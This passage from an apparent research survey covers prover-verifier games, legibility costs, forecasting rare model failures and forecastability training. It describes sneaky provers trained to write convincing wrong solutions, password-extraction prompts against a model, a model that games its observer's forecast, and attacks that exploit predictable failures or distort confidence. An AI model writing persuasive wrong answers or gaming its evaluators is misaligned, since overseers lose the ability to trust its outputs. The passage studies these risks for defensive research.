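L = −log σ(V(z⁺) − V(z⁻)),

where V is the verifier's score and σ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the verifier scores the right solution further above the wrong one.

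The researchers then hold the verifier fixed and train the prover on a separate half of the problems. The same model is instructed to act either as a helpful prover, which should write correct and convincing solutions, or as a sneaky prover, which should write incorrect but convincing ones. It writes several solutions to a problem in one role, and V′ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the group. If V′ is positive, the reward is V′ for a solution that fits the role and −V′ for one that doesn't. If V′ is zero or negative, the reward is −1. For example, a helpful prover gets 0.8 for a correct solution that scores 0.8 above average, −0.8 for an incorrect one with the same score, and −1 for any solution that scores at or below average, even a correct one.

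The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, go into the verifier's training data for the next round, so old tricks stop working. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives the example of a word problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover set the problem up correctly but wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. By round 3, its arithmetic was correct, but it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya and so gave the father's age as 75.

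In theory, the prover's reward should put fitting its role ahead of convincing the verifier. When Kirchner and colleagues tried this, the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. The two provers wrote so differently that a very small classifier could tell them apart throughout training. The researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise their styles instead of checking the mathematics.

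### How well people could check the solutions

Kirchner and colleagues first trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became accurate, but it began to solve each problem several ways in one response. Later, its text was largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

In the main human test, 75 paid checkers had 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. They made 15,983 judgments on a balanced mixture of right and wrong solutions. According to OpenAI, they made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a model trained heavily for correctness as on less optimised ones. When the model was trained with the game instead, checkers became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end they judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics.

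The wrong solutions in this test were the helpful prover's own mistakes, which are the failures a user would encounter. But Kirchner and colleagues report checkers' average accuracy over right and wrong solutions together, so the improvement may have come partly from checkers getting better at recognising right solutions. They also left out problems on which all of a prover's solutions were right or all were wrong, so the test doesn't cover the most consistent failures.

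There is less evidence about the sneaky solutions. In an earlier pilot study, which Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed, ten checkers had a minute for each solution. They caught a fairly high share of the errors, but the share fell in later rounds, which suggests the errors had become subtler. But the checkers saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could also explain the decline.

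To test the verifiers, the researchers trained new sneaky provers against them. These provers generally took longer to fool verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, none of the three types of attack fooled verifiers from after the initial round within 8,000 training steps. When it had a thousandth, two of the three types worked until round 4. Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, and the solutions were hard to read.

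Passing these tests is a much weaker guarantee than soundness, which covers every possible attack. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes Self-Proving Models, a 2025 method that uses a fixed verifier that must be sound against every prover. But someone has to specify that verifier by hand, which is possible only for tasks with a known checking procedure.

### The legibility tax

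The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the prover trained only for correctness. This difference is called the legibility tax. OpenAI reports that the game improved accuracy half as much as correctness training did, which implies that the starting model solved about 40%.

A rough calculation shows why the tax matters even to a user who cares mostly about avoiding errors. Suppose checkers misjudge 10% of legible solutions and 20% of illegible ones, in line with OpenAI's ratio, and that these rates are the same for right and wrong answers. The table shows what they would accept from 100 problems. The last row describes a model that is both accurate and legible.

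| Model | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, illegible | 64 | 4 | 5.9% |
| 60% accurate, legible | 54 | 4 | 6.9% |
| 80% accurate, legible | 72 | 2 | 2.7% |

The game halves the checkers' error rate but doubles the number of wrong answers they have to catch, so just as many get past them. It is a net benefit only if checkers misjudge more than 20% of legible solutions. Legibility is therefore much more useful if it doesn't reduce accuracy.

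Kirchner and colleagues give two reasons they may have overestimated the tax. The prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to justify it. Earlier versions of the model trained only for correctness were less accurate but easier to read, so stopping its training sooner might have given a better compromise. They suggest letting one model reason freely and training another to turn its reasoning into a legible solution.

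### Rewriting a finished solution

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts this suggestion into practice. Kim and Lee train a solver only for correctness and then freeze it. A translator rewrites the solver's solution so that it is easier to check, but must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator receives the correct answer and argues for a different one, and the verifier learns to tell right answers from wrong ones. Kim and Lee also separate completeness from correctness, so the verifier has to accept every right answer, but the solver may still get some problems wrong.

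The solver and translator were versions of Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from 2023, and the verifier was Qwen2-1.5B. The table shows their accuracy on 1,024 grade-school math problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator had little opportunity to lose accuracy, because its instructions included the solver's final answer. It kept that answer in 99.8% of test cases, so accuracy could not have changed by more than about 0.2 points. The experiment shows that a separate translator can preserve accuracy, but Kim and Lee did not test with people whether it makes solutions easier to check. They observed that the translations generally became shorter and more structured.

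The ordinary game also did worse in this comparison than in OpenAI's 2024 experiment, achieving only 27% of the solver's improvement over the untrained model, compared with half at OpenAI. Kim and Lee acknowledge that another main cause of their ordinary prover's low accuracy could be that it had to write its proof without reasoning first.

One sample translation suggests that shorter solutions can be harder to check. In the problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, for a total of 168. Before training, the translator calculated 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, it calculated 126 and gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote almost the same steps but answered 126, so its wrong answer followed more directly from the steps shown than the right one did. The game allows such gaps because the verifier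 only has to judge whether the final answer is right, not whether the steps lead to it, so a verifier that can do the addition itself doesn't need to see it.

### When the solver is wrong

At the theoretical equilibrium, the verifier scores every wrong answer zero, however the translator words it. So when the solver has made a mistake, a translator that keeps the answer gets the same reward whether it presents the faulty reasoning clearly or misleadingly. The theory relies entirely on the verifier to catch the error.

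In practice the verifier is imperfect, and the translator's reward depends on relative scores. The translator writes four versions of each solution, and Kim and Lee rescale the verifier's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A version earns −2 if it changes the answer or scores at or below the mean. Any other version earns its rescaled score, v′, if the solver was right and −v′ if the solver was wrong. The training algorithm makes a version more likely if its reward is higher than the average of the other three. The table gives an example with evenly spaced scores.

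| Rescaled score | Reward if solver is right | Difference from the others | Reward if solver is wrong | Difference from the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.34 | −2 | −1.93 | −2 | −0.74 |
| −0.45 | −2 | −1.93 | −2 | −0.74 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.33 | −0.45 | 1.33 |
| 1.34 | 1.34 | 2.53 | −1.34 | 0.14 |

When the solver is wrong, the best version is only slightly more convincing than average. Yet training also makes the most convincing version a little more likely, because the unconvincing ones receive even less reward. With four versions, the rescaled score can't exceed about 1.73, so an unconvincing account of a wrong answer always receives less reward than a convincing one. If three versions score above the mean, training can instead make the most convincing one less likely.

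The translator isn't told whether the solver was right. If it puts the probability of a correct solution at p, a score of v′ above the mean has an expected reward of (2p − 1)v′. It should therefore be as convincing as possible when p is above one half, and barely more convincing than average when p is below it, which is a weak incentive for restraint. But warning that the solution looks wrong, or correcting the answer, would probably lower the verifier's score and bring the full penalty. The reward also doesn't depend on how convincing the four versions are as a group, so it doesn't push the translator to make wrong answers less convincing overall.

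Kim and Lee had already trained the solver on the same problems, so the translator probably saw few mistakes from which to learn even this restraint. The verifier therefore has to catch the errors, and Kim and Lee don't report how many of the solver's wrong test answers it accepted.

People who read such a translation would see a tidy argument for a wrong answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured false trust, the share of answers people judged correct that were wrong. Participants accepted more answers when they saw a model's reasoning or explanation. False trust was very high when explanations gave only the case for an answer, and lowest when people saw arguments on both sides. A translator that also wrote the case against each answer might help people more.

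Wrong answers are also harder to judge than right ones. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) found that programmers were much better at recognising correct statements about what a piece of code should do than at spotting incorrect ones. They were about equally confident whether their judgment was right or wrong. They spent an average of 123 seconds on the incorrect statements they caught and 97 seconds on those they accepted. OpenAI's checkers had only 45 seconds, though their material was simpler.

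### Other estimates of the cost

Readable reasoning doesn't always reduce accuracy. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (*Beyond Correctness*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to write reasoning that another model could continue. They cut its reasoning off partway, gave the first part to a 3-billion-parameter model, and rewarded Qwen if the smaller model reached the right answer. The table compares this with training on correct answers alone.

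| Benchmark | Correct answers only | With the added reward |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| GSM8K | 89.4% | 92.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 11.6% | 14.8% |
| AMC 2023 | 52.8% | 53.5% |

Accuracy rose on all four sets of mathematics problems. The reward encourages reasoning that leads a weaker model to the right answer, but this may not help the weaker model notice a wrong one. Taking the most common of 64 answers also worked better after this training, which Lee and colleagues interpret as greater consistency. But a model that gave the same answer every time would gain nothing from voting, so the result doesn't show that the trained model's failures had become more consistent.

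*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) measured something similar in 12 existing models. The researchers gave two weak models gradually longer portions of a stronger model's reasoning and recorded how often the weak models reached the right answer. Across 84,396 pieces of reasoning, this measure had a correlation of −0.39 with the stronger model's accuracy, so the more accurate models tended to write reasoning that was less useful to the weak models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fit this pattern, ranking first for accuracy and 11th for usefulness, but Kimi K2 Thinking did not, ranking third for accuracy and first for usefulness. The models' overall ranks on the two measures have a correlation of only about −0.17, which is too weak to establish a trade-off from 12 models.

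Roytburg and colleagues also asked weak models to find errors, which is closer to what an observer needs. On competition mathematics, the errors that weak models flagged were more often real when the reasoning was more useful to them. On graduate-level science questions, this relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for the length of the reasoning, probably because the weak models lacked the necessary knowledge. Tests with planted errors also overstated how well the weak models detected errors. On gpt-oss-120b's mathematics, a score that penalises missed errors and false alarms was 0.83 when the researchers had planted the errors and 0.47 when the model had made them itself.

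Readability can also conflict with accuracy in the choice of training data. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, fine-tuned four small models on different kinds of reasoning about events that overlap in time. Raw reasoning from DeepSeek R1 gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models, but 100 participants gave it the lowest rating for clarity, about 3.4 out of 5. They rated short, program-generated reasoning about 4.8, but training on it gave some of the lowest accuracy. Participants did not have to find mistakes in the reasoning. Bhambri and colleagues recommend producing explanations for users separately from the reasoning that a model uses to reach its answer, much as Kim and Lee's translator does.

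### What checking adds to foresight

A failure counts as foreseeable if a checker rejects the wrong answer before anyone relies on it, but this is the last of the three moments when an observer could learn of the failure. Checking also takes someone's time, and an agent would have to submit each action for approval before taking it.

A check, like a stated confidence, applies to a single answer. An observer could look for subjects where the verifier often rejects the model's answers, but would miss subjects where the verifier makes the same mistakes as the model. The rewards in these games also do nothing to make failures follow a pattern.

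The decoupled game leaves almost all of the solver's answers unchanged, so an assessor trained on the solver's results would work about as well after translation as before. The ordinary game changes how the prover solves problems, so observers might have to learn to predict the prover's failures again.

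## Training rare failures to be forecast from small tests

Checking answers one at a time doesn't tell a developer how bad a model's worst failure will be over all its future uses, and a test before release can cover only a tiny fraction of those uses. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion uses would contain about a hundred. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) warn that events almost impossible to observe in testing will happen after release because so many people use the models.

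Statisticians can estimate a model's worst failure by extrapolating from the worst results in a test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) train the model so that this extrapolation is accurate. A forecaster using this method can predict how severe the worst failure will be, but not which use will cause it.

### Extending a line from the worst results

The forecasting method comes from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). It needs a risk score that shows how close each test case came to failure, even if none occurred. For a language model, the score can be based on p, the probability that a prompt produces the unwanted output. A developer can estimate p by sampling many outputs or, for a specific output, calculate it from the model's word probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert p into ψ = −log(−log p), using natural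 logarithms. A probability of one in a million scores −2.6, one in a hundred scores −1.5 and one half scores 0.4.

Let S(τ) be the share of uses that score above τ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reason to expect that at high scores the logarithm of S often follows a straight line:

log S(τ) ≈ aτ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit the line's slope a and intercept b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to rarer cases. They forecast the worst score for n uses as the score that one use in n exceeds, so S = 1/n and τ = −(log n + b)/a. If a = −1 and b = 0, then τ = log n, which is 6.9 for 1,000 uses and 13.8 for a million.

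They tested the method on two Claude models and their base versions, using prompts that another model had written to extract information about dangerous substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least about 3.5 orders. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

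The same line can forecast the chance that at least one use fails, which can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. If each of 1,000 prompts has a one in 1,000 chance of producing the unwanted output, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

### Why the line can miss

Suppose the line with slope −1 and intercept 0 describes a model's ordinary uses exactly, but the model also has a type of failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses and scores 20. A test of 1,000 uses has only a 1% chance of including this failure, while a million uses will include about ten cases. The forecast worst score for a million uses is still 13.8, but the actual worst score will be about 20. On that line, a score that high would occur only once in 485 million uses.

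Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast error into parts:

forecast − worst score = T + C − G + remainder.

A score's depth is y = −log S, where S is the fraction of uses that score at least that high, so one use in e^y scores at least as high as the score at depth y. The function q(y) gives that score. If q is a straight line, the method's main assumption holds.

| Part | Cause | Effect on the forecast | What training can change |
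|---|---|---|---|
| Rank term, T | The true rarity of each test score is unknown | Varies at random, usually too high on average | Its scale, but not its distribution relative to that scale |
| Curvature, C | Scores rise faster or slower with depth than a line | Too low if they speed up, too high if they level off | Its size and direction |
| Occupancy, G | The test lacks a rare, risky kind of case that occurs in deployment | Too low | Its size |
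| Remainder | The other terms are approximations | Small for some distributions, as large as T for others | Its size, through the shape of the scores |

The rank term arises even when q is perfectly straight. The usual rule places the highest of 1,000 test scores at a depth of 6.91 and the tenth highest at 4.61, which are 2.30 apart. Their true depths average 7.49 and 4.66, which are 2.83 apart. The rule therefore places the ten points too close together, and a line through them rises too fast. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, with 44 test cases and 891 deployment cases, this bias alone would make the average forecast correct for a deployment 2.7 times larger than the real one. A different rule for placing the points can remove the bias but not the random variation.

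In the rare-failure example, q is straight for ordinary uses, so C is zero. Apart from the rank term's noise, the whole 6.2-point shortfall comes from occupancy.

Forecasts can also be too low for real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, and forecast the risk that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues had seen fewer underestimates, perhaps because one model had written all their prompts for a substance from the same instructions, which would make a rare and unusual kind of prompt less likely to appear.

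Other researchers have tried to improve estimates without changing the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) measured the risk of each query in a test and used the results to forecast the worst risk on unseen queries. The forecasts were reliable, but the test and unseen queries came from a random split of a single set of 7,725 paraphrased queries, and the unseen part was only 2.3 times larger than the test. Another approach, importance sampling, runs more of the cases likely to fail and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. It can be accurate, but it causes many failures during the test, which may be dangerous if they are severe.

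No forecaster can work if ordinary cases reveal too little about the rare ones. A test of 1,000 uses that misses the failure that scores 20 looks the same as a test of a model without that failure. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the forecaster.

### Training an agent to be easy to evaluate

Schwarzer and Niekum took this idea from earlier work on average performance. Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025), in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent both to earn a high return, meaning its total reward, and to make that return easy to estimate. The objective to maximise is

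J − β·E[(V − V̂)²],

where J is the average return, V is the true expected return from a given starting point, V̂ is an evaluator's estimate of it, and β sets the weight on accurate evaluation. The evaluator sees how the agent performs in a few short trials and predicts its return from any other starting point. Deshmukh and colleagues compare the trials to a driving test.

If the evaluator is fixed, raising β can never increase the return of the agent that scores best under this objective. Suppose one agent has a return of 10 and a squared evaluation error of 4, while another has a return of 9 and an error of 1. With β = 0.1, the first agent scores 9.6 and the second 8.9, so training should select the first. With β = 0.5, they score 8 and 8.5, so training should select the second. Raising β changes the selection only when the new agent has a lower error. If that agent also had a higher return,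 it would already have been selected at the lower β. The argument doesn't depend on what the evaluator is, so it applies to any fixed method of forecasting.

Deshmukh and colleagues saw this trade-off in three simple video games. With a frozen evaluator, a higher β reduced both the evaluation error and the return. The agent could reduce the error only by adopting behaviour the evaluator already predicted well, even if other behaviour earned more. When they trained the evaluator alongside the agent, the return was close to that of ordinary training and the evaluation error generally stayed low.

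They also trained simulated robots this way. The table compares the average error in predicted returns with the lowest error that standard methods achieved for an ordinary agent.

| Robot | Error, best standard method | Error, evaluation-aware training | Return relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5.28 | 4.18 | 1.052 |
| Reacher | 35.30 | 13.90 | 1.000 |
| Ant | 15.80 | 16.47 | 0.999 |

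Predictions improved for two of the three robots with no loss of return. But this comparison changes both the agent and the evaluator, so it doesn't show that the agent itself became more predictable. In a navigation task, the best standard method had an error of 2.11 for the ordinary agent and 1.97 for the evaluation-aware one. The jointly trained evaluator had an error of 1.65 for the evaluation-aware agent, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the evaluator. The evaluation-aware agent's return was slightly lower than the ordinary agent's (−4.78 versus −4.61), but the difference was well within the margin of error.

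### The forecastability loss

Schwarzer and Niekum apply the same principle to rare failures, but keep the forecaster fixed as a straight line, which is simple enough for people to audit. At each training step, they split a large set of tasks at random into a small test and a large simulated deployment. They score the tasks, fit a line to the riskiest test cases and measure how well it predicts the riskiest deployment cases. The forecastability loss is

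L = Σ w_j (Q̂_j − Y_j)²,

where Y_j is the j-th highest score in the simulated deployment, Q̂_j is the forecast of that score, and w_j is a weight. The sum covers only scores rarer than anything the test could be expected to contain. With 44 test cases and 891 deployment cases, these are the 19 highest deployment scores. The weights give each tenfold increase in deployment size equal importance.

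Every part of this calculation is differentiable, so a training algorithm can compute how a small change in each score would affect the loss and adjust the model accordingly. A second term penalises changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

The loss penalises an overestimate as much as an equally large underestimate. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that a cautious developer can add a safety margin to an accurate forecast. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead proposes a loss that can penalise underestimates more heavily, but uses it to judge estimates for existing models, not to train new ones.

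### Accurate forecasts of a worse model

The forecastability loss doesn't distinguish between a safer model and a more dangerous one. In the example with the rare failure, the forecast was 13.8 and the worst score was 20. Training could make the forecast correct by lowering the rare failure's score to 13.8, or by raising the score of every ordinary use by 45%, so that the forecast for a million uses rose to 20. The second change would leave the worst failure as bad as before and make the ordinary ones worse. Rewards for calibration alone have a similar flaw, since a language model can satisfy them by giving wrong answers with zero confidence.

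This happened when Schwarzer and Niekum trained a model not to reveal a password, using the same split throughout and no safeguard. The squared forecast error on passwords outside the training set fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

The main safeguard is a mask on the gradients, which determine how training changes each score. The mask keeps a gradient only if following it would lower the score. When the forecast is too low, training can therefore lower the riskiest deployment scores but can't raise the riskiest test scores. It may also lower the less risky of the ten test scores, since this can make the line steeper. Scores can still rise despite the mask, because they all depend on the same model parameters and an update that lowers one may raise another.

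A fixed split also let the model overfit by raising the scores of the tasks in the test and leaving those in the deployment set unchanged. The forecast became accurate for that split, but the loss on new tasks was orders of magnitude higher than in training. Drawing a new split at every step prevents this because tasks move between the test and the deployment set.

Because the mask blocks every increase, a score that has fallen far below its original value can't rise back, and training tends to push all the scores down. This can also squeeze the scores closer together, which reduces the forecast error without making the line fit any better. For developers who want to keep the model close to the original, Schwarzer and Niekum replace the mask with an anchor, which lets a score rise to its original value but penalises any rise above it. They add another penalty if the spread of the riskiest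 scores changes too much, and call the combination minimal-change training.

### The password game

In the main language-model experiment, Qwen3-0.6B was given a secret one-word password in its instructions and told never to reveal it. Each prompt was an attempt to extract the password, and the risk score came from the probability that the model's next word would be the password. Most attempts were moderately difficult, but about 0.3% were adversarial prompts that a program had optimised against the model. The experiment deliberately created the occupancy problem by making these adversarial prompts so rare that a test of 44 prompts contained none about 87% of the time, while the 891 deployment prompts almost always contained at least one.

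Schwarzer and Niekum trained the model on 33 passwords and tested it on seven others. They compared forecastability training with two alternatives. Direct risk minimisation fine-tunes the model to make leaks less likely, without regard to the forecast. The other alternative left the model unchanged and applied a linear correction to the forecasts, based on past errors. The first two rows of the table show how many times smaller the squared forecast error became. The KL divergence measures how far the model's word probabilities on ordinary prompts moved from the original, with 0 meaning no change.

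| Measure | Forecastability training | Direct risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in squared forecast error | About 60-fold | Below 6-fold |
| The same, with the linear correction | About 75-fold | Below 6-fold |
| Fall in highest leak probability | About 40 orders of magnitude | About 40 orders of magnitude |
| KL divergence, first word generated | 0.0064 | 0.95 |
| KL divergence, first word of a direct reply | 1.35 | 2.44 |
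| Normal replies to 16 ordinary prompts | 14 to 16 | 0 to 9 |

The linear correction alone also reduced the error less than sixfold. A 60-fold reduction in squared error makes the typical error about eight times smaller. An earlier version of the study reported a factor of about 16 for direct risk minimisation, but this came from a mistake in plotting the points.

At the first word generated, the KL divergence after forecastability training was about 150 times smaller than after direct risk minimisation, but that word normally just opens the model's reasoning section. With reasoning turned off, at the point where Schwarzer and Niekum measured the risk of a leak, the divergence was only 1.8 times smaller. The sample replies are better evidence that forecastability training did less damage, since the original model replied normally to 15 of the 16 prompts.

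The better forecast had little practical value here because both kinds of training had made leaks so unlikely. If the chance of a leak is around one in 10^40, a tenfold error in the forecast hardly matters to a developer. A better test would check whether training can improve the forecast for a model that still has a noticeable risk of leaking.

### Better forecasts with smaller changes

Minimal-change training comes closer to that test. Schwarzer and Niekum applied it to Qwen3-0.6B on a version of the password game with stricter instructions and on toxic WildChat prompts. They pooled the forecast errors over many random splits. The table also shows the gain after they rescaled the scores to remove the benefit of squeezing them together. A gain below 1 means the rescaled forecast was worse than the original model's.

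| Measure | Passwords, mask | Passwords, minimal change | WildChat, mask | WildChat, minimal change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in squared forecast error | 185-fold | 4.4-fold | 6.4-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Gain after rescaling | 0.20 | 3.5 | 0.18 | 3.2 |
| KL divergence, first word generated | 0.0057 | 0.00046 | 22 | 0.00004 |
| Fall in highest risk, orders of magnitude | 44.5 | 2.6 | 45.9 | 1.7 |

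With the mask, the gain disappeared after rescaling, which suggests that it came from squeezing the scores together. Schwarzer and Niekum note that other rescalings would give different values, and that squeezed scores are still easier to forecast. But squeezing them this way changes the model a lot, and on WildChat it ruined the model's replies. With minimal-change training, the gain remained after rescaling and the model still answered normally.

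The anchor and the limit on spread worked only together. In the password game, the anchor alone reduced the squared error 1,091-fold, but the gain after rescaling was again 0.20. With the mask and the spread limit but no anchor, the forecast did not improve in either experiment.

The forecast improved for every new password and for 33 of the 40 new sets of WildChat prompts. In one set, which Schwarzer and Niekum chose because its original error was large, training reduced the typical forecast error from 1.5 orders of magnitude to 0.64, or from a factor of about 30 to a factor of about 4. The highest chance of an offensive first word fell from 3.2% to 0.04%. The risk rose on 12 of 2,300 prompts in this set, by less than 50%, and the largest rise across all 40 sets was about tenfold.

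Chance limits how much further the error could fall, because the forecast depends on which prompts happen to be in the test. Even if the scores had followed a perfectly straight line with a similar spread, the error would have fallen only 4.7-fold for passwords and 6.2-fold for WildChat. Larger tests leave more room for improvement. In a calculation with the line fitted to the 1,000 highest scores, instead of the 50 used on WildChat, a perfectly straight tail would have reduced the squared error 88-fold.

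### Rare traps in a gridworld

In the second main experiment, an agent that could see the whole layout of an 8 × 8 grid had ten moves to reach a goal. About 0.15% of layouts had many traps, and the rest had none. The risk score was the agent's regret, the gap between its expected return and the best possible return. A test had 96 layouts and a deployment had 1,920, of which about three on average had traps. The alternative to forecastability training here was training the agent directly for return on the same layouts.

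| Measure | Forecastability training | Training for return |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in squared forecast error | 14-fold | 15-fold |
| The same, with the linear correction | 52-fold | 26-fold |
| Increase in average return | 27% | 18% |
| Worst regret compared with the original | 1/3.5 | 1/2.6 |

Forecastability training had no advantage in forecasting until Schwarzer and Niekum added the linear correction, which by itself gave a sixfold reduction. The correction removed roughly three-quarters of the squared error left after forecastability training, compared with two-fifths after training for return. Forecastability training therefore seems to have left errors that were more regular and easier to remove with a simple formula.

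The rise in return in the gridworld shows that a partly trained agent can become more capable while its failures become more predictable, but not that predictable failure improves capability. The penalty that preserved the agent's ordinary behaviour directly rewarded its average return on its original training tasks, and Schwarzer and Niekum measured capability on those same tasks. The agent had also trained for only 500 steps beforehand, so it still had much to learn. Once an agent earns the highest return it can, any further objective can only leave that return unchanged or lower it, as in the trade-off that Deshmukh and colleagues proved.

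Schwarzer and Niekum could calculate regret exactly in this small world, which is impossible in most real tasks. They therefore repeated the experiment with returns estimated from a few attempts at each layout. With eight attempts, forecastability training reduced the squared error 21.8-fold, and training for return reduced it 7.6-fold. With sixteen, the reductions were 29.7-fold and 10.4-fold. Forecasts still improved with fewer than eight attempts per layout, even with only one, where the estimates are noisiest.

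### Larger models and unfamiliar failures

When Schwarzer and Niekum first trained their largest model, which had 8 billion parameters, the squared forecast error fell only 1.44-fold. The reduction was small because the training was too short and the original error was already low, as the model leaked the password almost every time on many prompts. After they strengthened the instructions and generated new adversarial prompts, the error fell at least 131-fold at each of the four sizes they tested, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The reduction therefore does not simply shrink with model size over that range, but it does depend heavily on the task.

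A model could also lower its risk score without becoming safer. The score in the password game covers only the first word of a reply, so training might have taught the model to reveal the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them only after the first word. The versions trained for forecastability or directly for low risk never leaked it. In the same game, training also improved forecasts made with five methods it had not used, so the model had not simply adapted to one forecasting method.

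The simulated deployments were only about 20 times larger than the tests in the two main experiments, and about eight times larger on WildChat. Jones and colleagues forecast for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than their tests, and a developer preparing for billions of uses may have to go further. Forecastability training is also harder to extend, because the developer must score whole simulated deployments during training. Schwarzer and Niekum expect it to be most useful when a developer needs many forecasts from small tests, such as one for each new set of tasks.

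Users may also behave differently from testers. When the tests contained only the mildest kind of password prompt and the deployment contained the others, the original model's squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Training with the same mismatch reduced the error 58.7-fold, almost as much as when the tests and deployment matched, but this training required examples of the deployment prompts.

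That requirement matters most for unfamiliar failures. The adversarial prompts and trapped layouts were rare in the small tests, but the training sets included both, so training could lower their scores or bring them closer to the line. If a type of failure appeared in neither the training set nor the test, the loss could not directly correct it, and the forecast could still be far too low.

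## How predictable failures and warning signals can be exploited

A forecast of where a model fails is also useful to someone who wants it to fail. An attacker can target a known weakness or tamper with the warning that should reveal it, and a company can fake a warning to turn away customers it doesn't want. Keeping failures random is usually a poor defence, because it does little to stop an attacker who can try many times. Training also carries a risk, because a model whose reward depends on an observer's forecast may learn to satisfy the observer instead of becoming easier to predict.

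### A model that fails on 2% of inputs

Suppose an erratic model has a 2% chance of failing on any input, independently on each run, while a steady model always fails on the same 2% of inputs and everyone knows which ones. Users of the steady model can avoid every failure by using something else for those inputs, but users of the erratic model have to check its answers.

An attacker who knows which inputs make the steady model fail can cause a failure on the first try. The erratic model fails at random on 2% of tries, so the attacker's chance of causing at least one failure is 18% after ten tries and about 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) after a hundred. If a program can send a hundred requests for a few cents, the randomness delays the attacker only slightly.

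Randomness protects better when attempts are limited. If each unsuccessful attempt carries a 10% chance that the operator notices and permanently blocks the attacker, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being blocked is 0.02/(1 − 0.98 × 0.9), or about 17%. Randomness also protects better when the attacker can't recognise a success, because the two successes expected in a hundred attempts are of little use if the attacker can't tell them from the other 98 responses.

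The attacker also has to want what the failure produces. A steady model that errs only on Icelandic tax law doesn't help someone who wants malicious software, whereas the erratic model will eventually fail on any request, including the most dangerous ones. A known weakness is more serious if it depends on how a request is worded, since an attacker may be able to reword any request to trigger it.

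Keeping a fixed weakness secret prevents its exploitation only until someone finds it. An attacker who tries inputs at random needs as many attempts to find the first failure as with the erratic model, but can then repeat it and tell others. The developer can act first by correcting the weakness, refusing those inputs or sending them to a person. This reduces coverage by at most 2% and leaves the attacker no failure to exploit, whereas random failures would require checking every output.

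Partial forecasts also help both attackers and operators. If an assessor can identify inputs on which the model fails 20% of the time, an attacker with access to the assessor has an 89% chance of causing at least one failure in ten tries. The operator can use the same assessor to keep those inputs from the model. Developers therefore have good reason to publish forecasts of failures that hurt only the user, such as wrong arithmetic, and to restrict forecasts of failures that an attacker could exploit until they have blocked those failures.

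### Protecting confidence and deferral

Some attacks distort a model's confidence, which serves as a warning signal, without changing its answer. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) shows that small changes to an image can make a classifier's confidence misleading without changing its accuracy. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, 2024) found the same weakness in several types of image classifier, and significant limits to the available defences. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) found that altered inputs can also distort the confidence that language models state in words, and that common defences did little or made matters worse.

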